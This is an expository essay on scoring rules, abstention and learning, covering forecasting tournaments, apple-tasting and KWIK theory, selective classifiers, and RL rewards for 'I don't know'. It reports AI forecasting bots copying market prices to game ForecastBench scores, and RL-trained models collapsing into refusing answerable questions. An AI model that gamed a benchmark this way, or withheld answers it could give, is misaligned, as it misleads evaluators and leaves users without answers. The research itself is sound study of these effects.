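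A forecaster can also be silent for part of the time a question is open. If a site averages scores only over the days since the forecaster's first entry, waiting for news improves the score. Good Judgment Open weighted the score by participation, the share of the question's open time during which the forecaster had an active forecast. Sempere and Lawsen found a serious flaw in this, because if an event happened early, the site closed the question and based the whole score on the days until then.

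They give the example of an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for a year. A forecaster enters p for the first two weeks and zero after that. If the event happens, the first forecast decides the entire score. If it doesn't, the same forecast counts for only 2 weeks out of 52. The expected loss is

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

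which is lowest when p is about 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% does best by reporting 74%. Dividing by the question's planned length instead of its actual length gives the first two weeks the same weight in both cases, and 10% becomes the best report again.

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the ACE tournament, where other participants voted against fixing it. Its private platform for superforecasters, whom it selects for their record of accuracy, used a proper scoring rule.

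### Coverage and hidden periods

Metaculus, another public forecasting site, has tried to make both silence and copying unprofitable. The rules that Metaculus (2022) described treated a missing forecast as the community's median forecast for that day. The daily score was the logarithm of the ratio between the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome and the community's, so matching the median scored zero. Metaculus also measured *coverage*, the share of the question period for which the forecaster had a forecast standing. It multiplied coverage by e raised to the power of the total score, and divided the prize money in proportion to the result.

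A forecaster who never answered had zero coverage and won nothing. A bot that copied the median also had a total score of zero, but its full coverage gave it e⁰ = 1 share. Copying was lucrative because the median forecast is better than most individual ones. Metaculus calculated that such a bot would have won its Trade Signal Tournament and taken about 15% of the prize pool. Ten people running such bots could have taken most of the money.

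Metaculus responded by hiding the median at the start of each question. In its worked example with a $1,000 prize pool, a copying bot still won $68 when coverage counted throughout the question, but nothing when only coverage from the hidden period counted. A smarter bot could enter 50% while the median was hidden and copy it afterwards. Using data from two tournaments, Metaculus estimated that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's life would put even this bot in the bottom half. Hiding it throughout would stop copying completely, but Metaculus also aims to give the public good forecasts.

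Metaculus replaced this system in March 2024. It now ranks forecasters by the sum of their *peer scores*, according to its *Scores FAQ*. A peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and those of everyone else on the question, multiplied by 100. Peer scores on a question average zero, and a forecaster who skips it also gets zero, so those who expect to do worse than average have a reason to skip.

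Once the community forecast is visible, copying it is still better than staying silent, because it usually beats the average participant. Some contests remove this incentive by using *spot scores*, which normally count only the forecast standing when Metaculus reveals the community forecast.

Prize money is now proportional to the square of the total peer score, with nothing for a negative total. Good forecasters therefore lose a lot of prize money by skipping questions. Someone who expects to gain 10 points per question would total 50 after five questions and 100 after ten, which square to 2,500 and 10,000. Answering twice as many questions therefore earns about four times as much, if the rest of the field stays the same.

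Squaring also gives forecasters a reason to gamble. The expected square of a total is the square of its expected value plus its variance, so bolder forecasts can raise the expected prize even when they lower the expected score. With independent questions, the variance grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the squared expected value grows with the square of that number. This is why Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

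### Why prizes distort even compulsory forecasts

Making every forecast compulsory does not stop forecasters from gambling for a prize. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, consider a contest between two people over a single event, with one prize for the better score. Anna thinks the event has an 80% chance and Ben thinks 90%. If both report honestly, Anna wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, her expected Brier score gets worse, but she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

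The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results said he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the prize places, rather than the one he expected to be most accurate.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five numerical questions and a player who knew the true distribution behind every one. Against 30 other players, this perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest and 17.3% of the time when distorting two forecasts. The incentive to distort a single forecast was much weaker after about ten questions. Replying to their earlier post, *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, a Metaculus representative said that having more than 20 questions would probably make winning through extreme forecasts very unlikely. But in another of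 Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, with 100 players and 30 questions, the perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while players whose forecasts were slightly off-centre did so about 15% of the time.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule for picking a single winner without chance can always make honesty the unique best strategy. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some lies must do as well as the truth.

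They propose a lottery instead, in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of the prize. With two players, each player's chance can be one half plus half the difference between their own score and their opponent's, where a score is 1 minus the Brier loss. Suppose Anna believes an event is 80% likely and Ben reports 90%. She expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80%, and 49.4% if she reports 95%. Anna does best by reporting honestly, but the winner is chosen almost at random. With many events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance of choosing the best forecaster then approaches certainty as the number of events grows, and honesty remains the best strategy provided that learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others.

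### Vague words

Forecasters can also avoid a score by using words too vague to grade. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came, so the same phrase would have a Brier loss of 0.04 if read as 20% and 0.64 if read as 80%.

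Kent proposed attaching a range of numbers to each expression, so that "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. Philip Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment Project, went further and argued that forecasters should be asked for the numbers themselves. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner argue that vague language lets forecasters claim success whatever happens and denies them the feedback they need to improve. A number leaves less doubt than a phrase about what the forecaster meant. One objection is that a figure like 65% suggests more precision than anyone has, but a number can express a rough judgement as well as a phrase can.

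Roesch pointed out that numbers also help because competitors have an incentive to withhold useful information or even publish misleading explanations. Everyone on his company's platform can still see the probability each competitor entered, so an explanation that contradicts its author's forecast is easy to spot.

Requiring a forecast does not guarantee an informative one. Metaculus also publishes a *baseline score*, which compares each forecast with chance. On a yes/no question, a forecast of 50% always scores zero, the same as making no forecast.

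### AI entrants

Submitting one more forecast takes an AI system very little effort, so organisers have less reason to worry about gaps than about copying. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of economic, financial and conflict statistics, according to Epoch AI. Each fortnightly round has about 500 questions. A new entrant joins the tournament leaderboard after 50 days, according to the institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*.

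Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* criticises some AI systems for copying market prices. It cites a finding by ForecastBench's organisers that GPT-4.5, when its prompt included those prices, submitted the exact market value on 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a percentage point of it. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but it did not produce these figures.

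The scoring rule makes it attractive to copy the market price. *The copier line* reports that ForecastBench measures the difficulty of market questions by the squared error of the market price. An entrant that copies the price therefore scores exactly the average difficulty, which was 0.077 in that analysis. ForecastBench converts scores into a *Brier Index* by taking the square root, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100. The copier would get about 72, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters. Answering 50% throughout gives about 50 on questions of average difficulty, so an entrant with no view of its own does much better by copying the market price.

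The organisers made this index their main measure in early 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) reports that superforecasters then scored 70.6 and the two best AI systems 67.9, or Brier scores of about 0.086 and 0.103. The institute first said the index was strictly proper, but corrected this in March 2026. On a single question, the square root of the Brier loss is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and scoring by that difference rewards exaggeration, as Skylar's pay did. Over hundreds of questions the distortion should be small, because the square root is taken of the average loss, which any one forecast barely changes.

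Metaculus has published quarterly comparisons of bots with professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review that draws on four of them, found that capping forecasts was the practice that best distinguished the more successful of the winning bots in autumn 2025. A cap keeps forecasts from coming too close to 0% or 100%, which protects a bot from the logarithmic score's heavy penalty for confident mistakes. It is a hedge if the bot's original probability was accurate, and a sensible correction if the bot was overconfident.

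If FutureEval follows Metaculus's general tournament rules, a bot that crashes before submitting a forecast scores zero on that question, the same as an average competitor. On ForecastBench, the same crash counts as a forecast of 50%. This barely hurts the bot's score if the event was a toss-up. But if the bot would have forecast 97% for an event that then happened, its Brier loss rises from 0.0009 to 0.25.

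## What does a learner lose by staying silent?

What a learner loses by staying silent depends first on whether it still sees the outcome. A bot that crashes before submitting a forecast can look up what happened and learn from it, whereas a bank that rejects a loan applicant never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

| The learner sees the outcome | Example | What silence does |
|---|---|---|
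| whatever it says | tomorrow's weather | hides nothing |
| only after acting | a loan | hides the outcome |
| only after admitting ignorance | a question passed to an expert | reveals the outcome |

With most forecasting questions, as with the weather, a learner can see the outcome even after staying silent. On the four days when Omar abstained under the 85% rule, he could still see whether it rained and compare that with his private expectation.

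### Learning only from the apples you taste

*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) gave the loan problem its standard form. A learner sees items one at a time and accepts or rejects each. Accepting a bad item and rejecting a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an item was good only by accepting it. A later paper, also called *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of a spam filter, which rarely gets corrected because users seldom check what it has blocked. A rejection is a prediction, not an abstention, but like an abstention it keeps the learner from seeing the outcome.

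Suppose a bank gets 10,000 loan applications from people in many trades, and only people in one trade, roofing, repay. The bank doesn't know which trade it is. If it could see how every applicant would have turned out, it could reject everybody until a rejected roofer proved to be a good risk, and make only one mistake. If it sees only the results of its own loans, it would never learn that roofers repay by rejecting everybody, so it has to lend to some people it expects to default. If it lends to each applicant with probability q, it makes at most about 10,000 × q bad loans and turns away about 1/q roofers before it finds one. The total number of mistakes is lowest when q is 1%, with about 100 of each kind.

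This matches a general bound that Long and colleagues proved. If a learner who sees every outcome accepts at most M₊ bad items and rejects at most M₋ good ones, an apple taster can adapt that learner's method to make at most M₊ + 2√(T × M₋) mistakes on average over T items. For the bank, M₊ is 0, M₋ is 1 and T is 10,000, so the bound is 200 mistakes.

If every trade except roofing repaid, the bank could lend to everybody and learn the rule from one bad loan. Apple tasting therefore puts the learner at a disadvantage when the rare cases worth finding are among the items it would reject. Raman and colleagues prove that, when one of the learner's candidate rules fits the data perfectly, the worst-case number of mistakes over T rounds stays constant, grows like √T or grows like T. The √T case never occurs for a learner who sees every outcome. When the data are noisy, the disadvantage mostly disappears,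 because the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule grows roughly like √T whether or not the learner sees every outcome.

The bank lent at random, but randomness isn't essential. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gave the first widely applicable method without it. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose the order of the items, as a company does when it decides which job applicants to interview next. For some problems, this cuts the number of mistakes to a constant or to something that grows no faster than log T. Choosing the order wouldn't help the bank much. If the applications came from 100 trades with 100 applicants each, the bank would have to either try nearly every trade, making up to 99 bad loans, or risk turning away 100 roofers.

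Practical systems use the same remedy, occasionally checking a case they would otherwise skip. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes a system that predicts whether a rule of thumb will agree with an expert. When it predicts agreement, it normally doesn't consult the expert and so can't find out if it was wrong. To catch these mistakes, it sometimes consults the expert anyway.

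### Learning by admitting ignorance

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner in the opposite position. In its KWIK model, the learner must give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", and it sees the truth only after saying "I don't know". One inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. The aim is to limit how often the learner says "I don't know" while keeping the chance of failure below a small number δ.

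The simplest method keeps a list of every hypothesis that still fits the evidence. The learner answers when all of them agree and otherwise says "I don't know". The outcome it sees after each admission rules out at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses makes at most N − 1 admissions. In one of the paper's examples, a bar has an instigator, who starts a fight whenever he is present, and a peacemaker, who prevents it if he is there too. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner can predict every evening after at most 89 admissions. Memorizing the result for each possible group of regulars could take 1,024 admissions.

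Admitting ignorance can also lead a learner to evidence it would otherwise miss. Li and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly chooses among three routes and learns the cost of each stretch by travelling it. After one trip along the middle route, which costs 13, an ordinary statistical fit estimates that the top route costs 14, so the agent always takes the middle route and never discovers that the top one costs 12. An agent that recognizes it has no evidence about one stretch of the top route has a reason to try that route.

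KWIK learners are very cautious because they are not allowed to make mistakes. The paper's method needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses to estimate a coin's chance of heads to within ε, with a risk of failure δ. For an accuracy of 5 percentage points and a 5% risk of failure, that is about 738 tosses, and the learner answers "I don't know" on every one. A forecaster who had to give a probability from the start would typically be within 5 points after 100 tosses.

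For some problems, this caution makes learning extremely slow. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives an example much like the bank's, in which exactly one of 2ⁿ possible inputs is positive. A learner who always guesses "negative" makes one mistake and then knows the rule, but one who may never be wrong can need to say "I don't know" 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is more than a million when n is 20. In this paper's version of the model, the learner sees the truth every time, even after giving an answer, so the long silence comes entirely from the ban on mistakes.

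With 5,000 hypotheses, allowing a single mistake cuts the worst case from 4,999 admissions of ignorance to about 100. When only a small minority of the remaining hypotheses disagrees, the learner sides with the majority, so a mistake leaves only that minority to sort through. When the minority is large, the learner says "I don't know", and seeing the correct answer eliminates many hypotheses at once.

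Silence can also benefit a learner. Suppose an alarm has 20 switches, and any one of an unknown subset sets it off. In the worst case, a learner who must always answer will make 20 mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues give a method that says "I don't know" when the answer depends on a single untested switch, and predicts an alarm when it depends on two or more. It makes at most 10 mistakes, and its mistakes and admissions together never exceed 20. If an admission is penalized less than a mistake, this method has a lower worst-case penalty than a learner who must always answer.

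### When the trainer knows the answer but the model doesn't hear it

Svyrydenko's appointment as Ukraine's prime minister is public knowledge, so a language model training on the question of who would get the job could learn from the outcome even if it had declined to answer. Whether it does depends on the training method. Supervised training shows the model the correct answer and makes "Svyrydenko" more likely, even if the model would have named somebody else or declined to answer.

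Reinforcement learning scores only the model's own replies, and the score for "I don't know" doesn't depend on who got the job. If every reply in a GRPO group is "I don't know", the model learns nothing from the question, even though the trainer has the answer.

A guess reveals the right name only if it happens to be correct, and silence makes that much rarer. If a model names Svyrydenko in 10% of its replies, a group of eight replies has a 57% chance of including her name at least once. If the same model starts abstaining 90% of the time and names her in 10% of the remaining replies, the chance falls to under 8%. This loss can compound, and in some experiments covered in the next section, models stop attempting hard questions.

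Requiring a probability works better than requiring a name. Suppose a model samples forecasts ranging from 20% to 40% for an event, and the event happens. Under the Brier score, the 40% forecast earns the best reward, so training makes the model more likely to repeat it and less likely to repeat the 20% forecast. The model learns to raise its forecast even though no reply was simply "right". This fails only when all the sampled forecasts are the same.

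A trainer who permits silence can recover some of the lost information by adding supervised training on the correct answers. The trainer can also grade a best guess that the user never sees, much as Terven and colleagues graded hidden answers.

### Classifiers trained with an option to abstain

Before language models, researchers tried building the option to abstain into image classifiers. The usual alternative was to train a network to classify every image and then apply a rule like Chow's to its confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, argued that a network should learn from the start which images it will have to classify. They compared this to an exam on ten topics in which students answer any five questions. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob's mother makes him study all ten.

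SelectiveNet has one output that names the category and another that decides whether to release the answer. Training minimizes the error rate among the answered images and adds a penalty if coverage falls below a target. Training with only these two outputs works poorly because the network concentrates on part of the training set before it has learned accurate basic features, and it tends to settle on the wrong part. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore added a third output that must classify every training image, gave it half the weight in the loss, and ignored it after training. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) also describes the extra output as a guard against overfitting to the confident cases.

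*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats abstention as money a gambler holds back. The network divides a stake among the possible categories and a reserve. The amount bet on the correct category is multiplied by *o*, the reserve keeps its value, and the rest is lost. Training maximizes the logarithm of the resulting total.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, networks trained with o below 6.3 learned only to abstain. An untrained network has about a 10% chance of picking the right category. With o at 2.2, its bets return an average of 0.22 for every 1 staked, so it does best by keeping everything in reserve. Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by training these networks in the ordinary way for 100 passes through the data before introducing the option to abstain.

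These networks were trained with the correct category of every image throughout, so missing feedback can't explain the failure. The formula for the loss suggests that the option to abstain can itself weaken learning. In ordinary training, when a network assigns the correct category a probability of 0.1%, the gradient pushes that category's score up with a strength of 0.999. When the gambling network puts 0.1% on the correct category and nearly all the rest in reserve, that strength is only about 0.0012.

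Once trained, though, these networks did better than a plain confidence threshold. The table gives error rates on the CIFAR-10 images each method answered. It includes *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), which also has an abstention category but uses the network's own predictions during training.

| Method | 100% coverage | 95% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on ordinary confidence | 6.79% | 4.55% | 2.89% |
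| SelectiveNet | 6.79% | 4.16% | 2.43% |
| Deep Gamblers | 6.12% | 3.49% | 2.19% |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 6.05% | 3.37% | 1.93% |

Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training are ahead even at 100% coverage, where no method rejects anything. At least part of their advantage must therefore come from classifying better, rather than from choosing better when to abstain. Liu and colleagues suspected this, suggesting that their loss gave the network a better internal representation of the images.

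In later experiments, researchers ignored the learned selection scores and ranked images by the classifier's own category scores. This lowered error rates at every coverage level on every dataset tried, with no extra computation. The training had improved the classifier, but the learned selector was worse than the classifier's own confidence, which it was meant to replace.

Mao and colleagues got their best results by training the classifier on every example first and then training the rejector. On CIFAR-10 and two other image sets, this consistently did better than methods that treat abstention as one more category, while training both parts together did only about as well as those methods. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) still lists a simple confidence measure, the classifier's highest category probability, as a popular selection score, alongside methods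 that combine several networks or several stages of one network's training.

For forecasting, these results favour learning from every question and deciding afterwards which answers to release. This evidence is indirect because the classifiers learned from labelled images, while a language model learning by reinforcement isn't shown the correct answer to a question it skips.

### Do people learn more when they have to guess?

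Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009), in *Unsuccessful Retrieval Attempts Enhance Subsequent Learning*, asked people to learn loosely related word pairs, such as "whale" and "mammal". For some pairs, participants saw the first word and had eight seconds to guess the second, then saw both for five seconds. For others, they saw both words for all thirteen seconds. The researchers excluded the few correct guesses. Participants later remembered more of the pairs they had guessed wrongly than of the pairs they had only studied, even though they had seen the answers for less time.

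Later studies differ on how far the benefit extends. *Making Related Errors Facilitates Learning, but Learners Do Not Know It* (Huelser and Metcalfe, 2012) found it for related words but not for unrelated ones. *The Benefit of Generating Errors During Learning* (Potts and Shanks, 2014) did find it for unfamiliar vocabulary, where people had little to base a guess on. *Does Incorrect Guessing Impair Fact Learning?* (Kang, Pashler and colleagues, 2011) came closest to comparing forced commitment with permitted silence. Some participants had to guess at obscure facts they didn't know, and this made little difference to whether they later remembered the correct answer.

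In all these studies, people guessed an answer, saw the truth within seconds or minutes, and then had to remember it. Forecasters may wait months for an outcome, and they need to learn how often events of a certain kind happen rather than memorize one result. The memory studies are therefore some evidence for making people name an answer, but little evidence about whether to make them give a probability.

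Research on hindsight offers a better reason to want a number in advance. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students how likely various results were. *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975) reports that students who later tried to recall their estimates tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. A forecaster who stays silent still sees the outcome, but has no record to correct a flattering memory of what they expected.

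### What people leave out

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, compared forced and free answers from the same people. Participants first had to answer every general-knowledge question and rate their confidence in each answer. They then retook the test and could skip questions. For some, the penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one, so the confidence threshold for answering was 50%. For others, the penalty was ten times the reward, which raised the threshold to 91%.

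People's confidence predicted very well which answers they would withhold. The option to withhold made the answers they gave more accurate but reduced the number of correct ones, and the higher penalty strengthened both effects. A second experiment included questions chosen because wrong answers to them feel right, as "Sydney" does to many people asked for the capital of Australia. On these questions, the option to withhold improved accuracy much less because people couldn't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, a limit that forecasters who abstain also face.

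On exams, omissions also depend on temperament. A five-option question traditionally carries a penalty of a quarter of a mark for a wrong answer, so answering raises a student's expected mark only if their chance of being right is above 20%, the chance for a blind guess. A student who can rule out even one option has a 25% chance and gains 0.0625 marks on average by guessing. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, argue that a student trying to maximize their expected mark therefore has no reason to omit anything. Students still omit questions because they dislike risk or misjudge what they know, so scores under the penalty partly reflect those traits. Budescu and Bar-Hillel preferred to count correct answers and let everyone guess.

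Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave people history practice questions from American college admission tests. When there was no penalty for wrong answers, everyone answered every question. When each wrong answer lost them a quarter of a mark, women skipped more questions than men who knew the material equally well. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores*, studied a much larger group after Chile dropped the penalty from its university entrance exam. They found that the change shrank the gender gap in skipped questions by about 70%.

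A tournament that lets people stay silent could lose good forecasts from cautious people in the same way. Requiring probabilities would keep their forecasts in the data, though risk-averse forecasters could still report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe.

Confidence-based marking is meant to combine the benefits of forced commitment and permitted silence. *Confidence-Based Marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) describes a scheme from University College London in which students answer and choose one of three confidence levels. A correct answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks, depending on the level, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. The middle level has the best expected mark when the student is between 67% and 80% sure, and the top level when they are more than 80% sure.

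The scheme is the sum of three of the threshold games described earlier. The lowest level has a threshold of zero, so a student never loses by answering. Moving up to the middle level adds 1 mark for a correct answer and deducts 2 for a wrong one, which gives a threshold of 67%. Moving from the middle to the top level adds 1 or deducts 4, a threshold of 80%. Students therefore have to commit to an answer but can admit that it is a guess. A Brier score would also reward them for learning to tell 85% from 99%, but this scheme gives them no practice at that because both belong at the top level.

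## What happens when models are rewarded for saying "I don't know"?

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a language model usually gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This is the game with a threshold of zero, so a model that learns well from it should learn to guess.

### When silence earns nothing

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect of rewarding "I don't know" on four small open models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition maths problems, and every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable problems. One was adapted from a puzzle in which someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the solver must identify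 it from the average of the rest. The test version left out the words "starting with 1", which makes many answers possible. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Before training, one of the four models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable problems in a set of maths word problems. After training, it declined 8%, and the other three declined at most 1%. Shi and colleagues call this drop in refusals the *hallucination tax*. A hallucination is a confident falsehood.

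Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and giving the model a point for declining those, undid most of this effect. The same Qwen model then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on ordinary school maths and from 57% to 50% on a harder competition. It also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, although it had trained only on maths. However, the factual test contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined every question would have scored 100%.

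*AbstentionBench*, with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, supports the same conclusion. It compares two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on unanswerable questions. Their written reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out.

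Both models learned by imitating worked reasoning, though, so they are only indirect evidence about rewards. Tülu 3 is a better test because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the model imitated good answers and then learned from preferences between answers, but it fell after the last stage, which rewarded correct answers that a program could check.

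*Abstain-R1* more recently tested DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model. R1 declined fewer unanswerable questions than V3 on all three tests (52% against 58%, 9% against 31%, and 64% against 72%). These models all date from 2024 and 2025, and the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

A question that a model can't answer isn't necessarily unanswerable. For example, Ukraine's parliament was going to confirm somebody as prime minister, even if a forecaster was too unsure to give a name. To teach a model to abstain in such cases, trainers use a *three-outcome reward*, which assigns separate values to a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer.

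### One update, eight replies

Suppose the three values are 1, 0 and −1, which puts the confidence threshold at 50%. GRPO samples eight replies to a question, and the table shows how far each kind of reply scores above or below the group's average.

| Replies in the group | Average reward | Correct reply | Silent reply | Wrong reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 3 silent, 3 wrong | −0.125 | +1.125 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
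| 6 silent, 2 wrong | −0.25 | none | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 8 silent | 0 | none | 0 | none |

In the mixed group, training strongly encourages the correct answers and slightly encourages silence.

When a group has six silent replies and two wrong ones, it contains no correct answer to reinforce. The model becomes more likely to stay silent, so its next group on a similar question will probably contain even fewer attempts. Once all eight replies are silent, the reward no longer changes the model. A model that attempts a question 1% of the time will produce an all-silent group in 92% of cases, so there are few chances to reward a correct answer even if the model has become able to give one.

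Silence on one question isn't necessarily permanent, because training on other questions changes the same network. Many trainers also penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which moves it slightly back towards that behaviour. But if the model has gone silent on every question, the reward can no longer lead it to start answering again.

Two wrong attempts can be bad luck, so the average push matters more than the push from any one group. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, calculate this average for a general family of rewards. Suppose k of n replies attempt an answer, and each attempt has probability p of being correct. If a correct answer scores 1, silence 0 and a wrong answer −1, then on average an attempt scores (2p − 1) × (n − k)/n above the group's mean, and a silent reply scores (1 − 2p) × k/n above it. On average, training therefore makes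 attempts more likely when p is above 50% and less likely when it is below, as Chow's rule requires.

However, p is the model's current accuracy. If a model is right 30% of the time on some kind of question but could reach 80% with practice, the reward pushes it towards saying "I don't know" before it has had that practice.

If GRPO's optional division by the standard deviation is used, the push towards silence in the group with six silent and two wrong replies is exactly the same whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 20. The size of the penalty then matters only in groups that also contain a correct answer.

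### The price in correct answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions using supplied search results. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained a second copy of the model with a reward of −1 for both silence and errors. The second copy answered almost every question, getting 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. The first answered 76%, getting 56.6% of all questions right and 19.4% wrong. Its share of correct answers was therefore less than 4 percentage points lower, while its share of wrong answers was 20 points lower. It also answered more questions correctly than the original model, which got 48.8% right.

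The trade-off between fewer errors and fewer correct answers is less favourable when a model knows less. Without search results, a Qwen model trained with the three-outcome reward answered only a third of the questions. It got 24.9% of all questions right and 8.7% wrong, compared with 35.3% and 64.5% for its counterpart that always answered.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The Llama model abstained on 15% of questions when the reward was −0.5, 24% when it was 0 and 34% when it was 0.5. They judged 0 the best value, but they scored the models by the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which also gives abstentions zero. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained at 0.5 scores slightly higher than the one trained at 0, by 51.6 to 49.2.

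In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) kept the reward for silence at 0 and trained a separate model for each error penalty they tested. They did not divide by the standard deviation, which would have weakened the penalty. The table shows their results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard competition maths.

| Penalty for an error | Confidence threshold | Correct | Silent | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
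|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halves errors and reduces correct answers by less than 1 point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduces correct answers by 19 points and errors by only 2.5 points. If the models at these two penalties are equally capable, about 88% of the additional "I don't know" responses replaced answers that would have been correct.

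Withholding correct answers is roughly what the reward should encourage here, though it seems wasteful. Raising the threshold from 83% to 91% should make the model withhold answers whose chance of being right lies between those figures, and most of those would be correct. The results fit less well when the penalty rises from 1 to 2. About 90% of the additional "I don't know" responses replaced correct answers, when the share should have been between 50% and 67%, though only 2% of the problems were involved.

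Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute. Mohamadi and colleagues instead trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the same range of penalties. A later section discusses this problem.

### When a model stops answering altogether

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and they varied the reward for saying "I don't know". The table gives the percentages of correct, wrong and "I don't know" replies.

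| Reward for silence | Confidence threshold | Granite (2 billion parameters) | Qwen (4 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's collapse is far too big to be noise. Before training, Granite was right on 47% of questions when it had to answer, and Qwen on 68%. Granite stopped answering most questions once the threshold rose above its average accuracy, while Qwen, whose average stayed above even the highest threshold, kept answering.

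An ideal forecaster would decide whether to answer each question separately, regardless of its average accuracy. Granite could presumably answer some questions reliably, and if it had been selective, it would have kept answering those. Bottman and Oblomkov offer an explanation for why it didn't. An update on one question also shifts the model's behaviour on others, and in their experiments with logic puzzles, training on one puzzle at first shifted behaviour on every other puzzle nearly as much. A model can therefore learn to stay silent in general long before it learns which questions to leave unanswered.

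The researchers tested the idea on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that got 70% of its attempts at school maths right. At that accuracy, answering scores higher on average than saying "I don't know" as long as the penalty for an error is below 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 points. With a penalty of about 9, both runs collapsed to answering at most 3% of problems. With a penalty of about 3, slightly above the threshold, the model kept answering in the only run.

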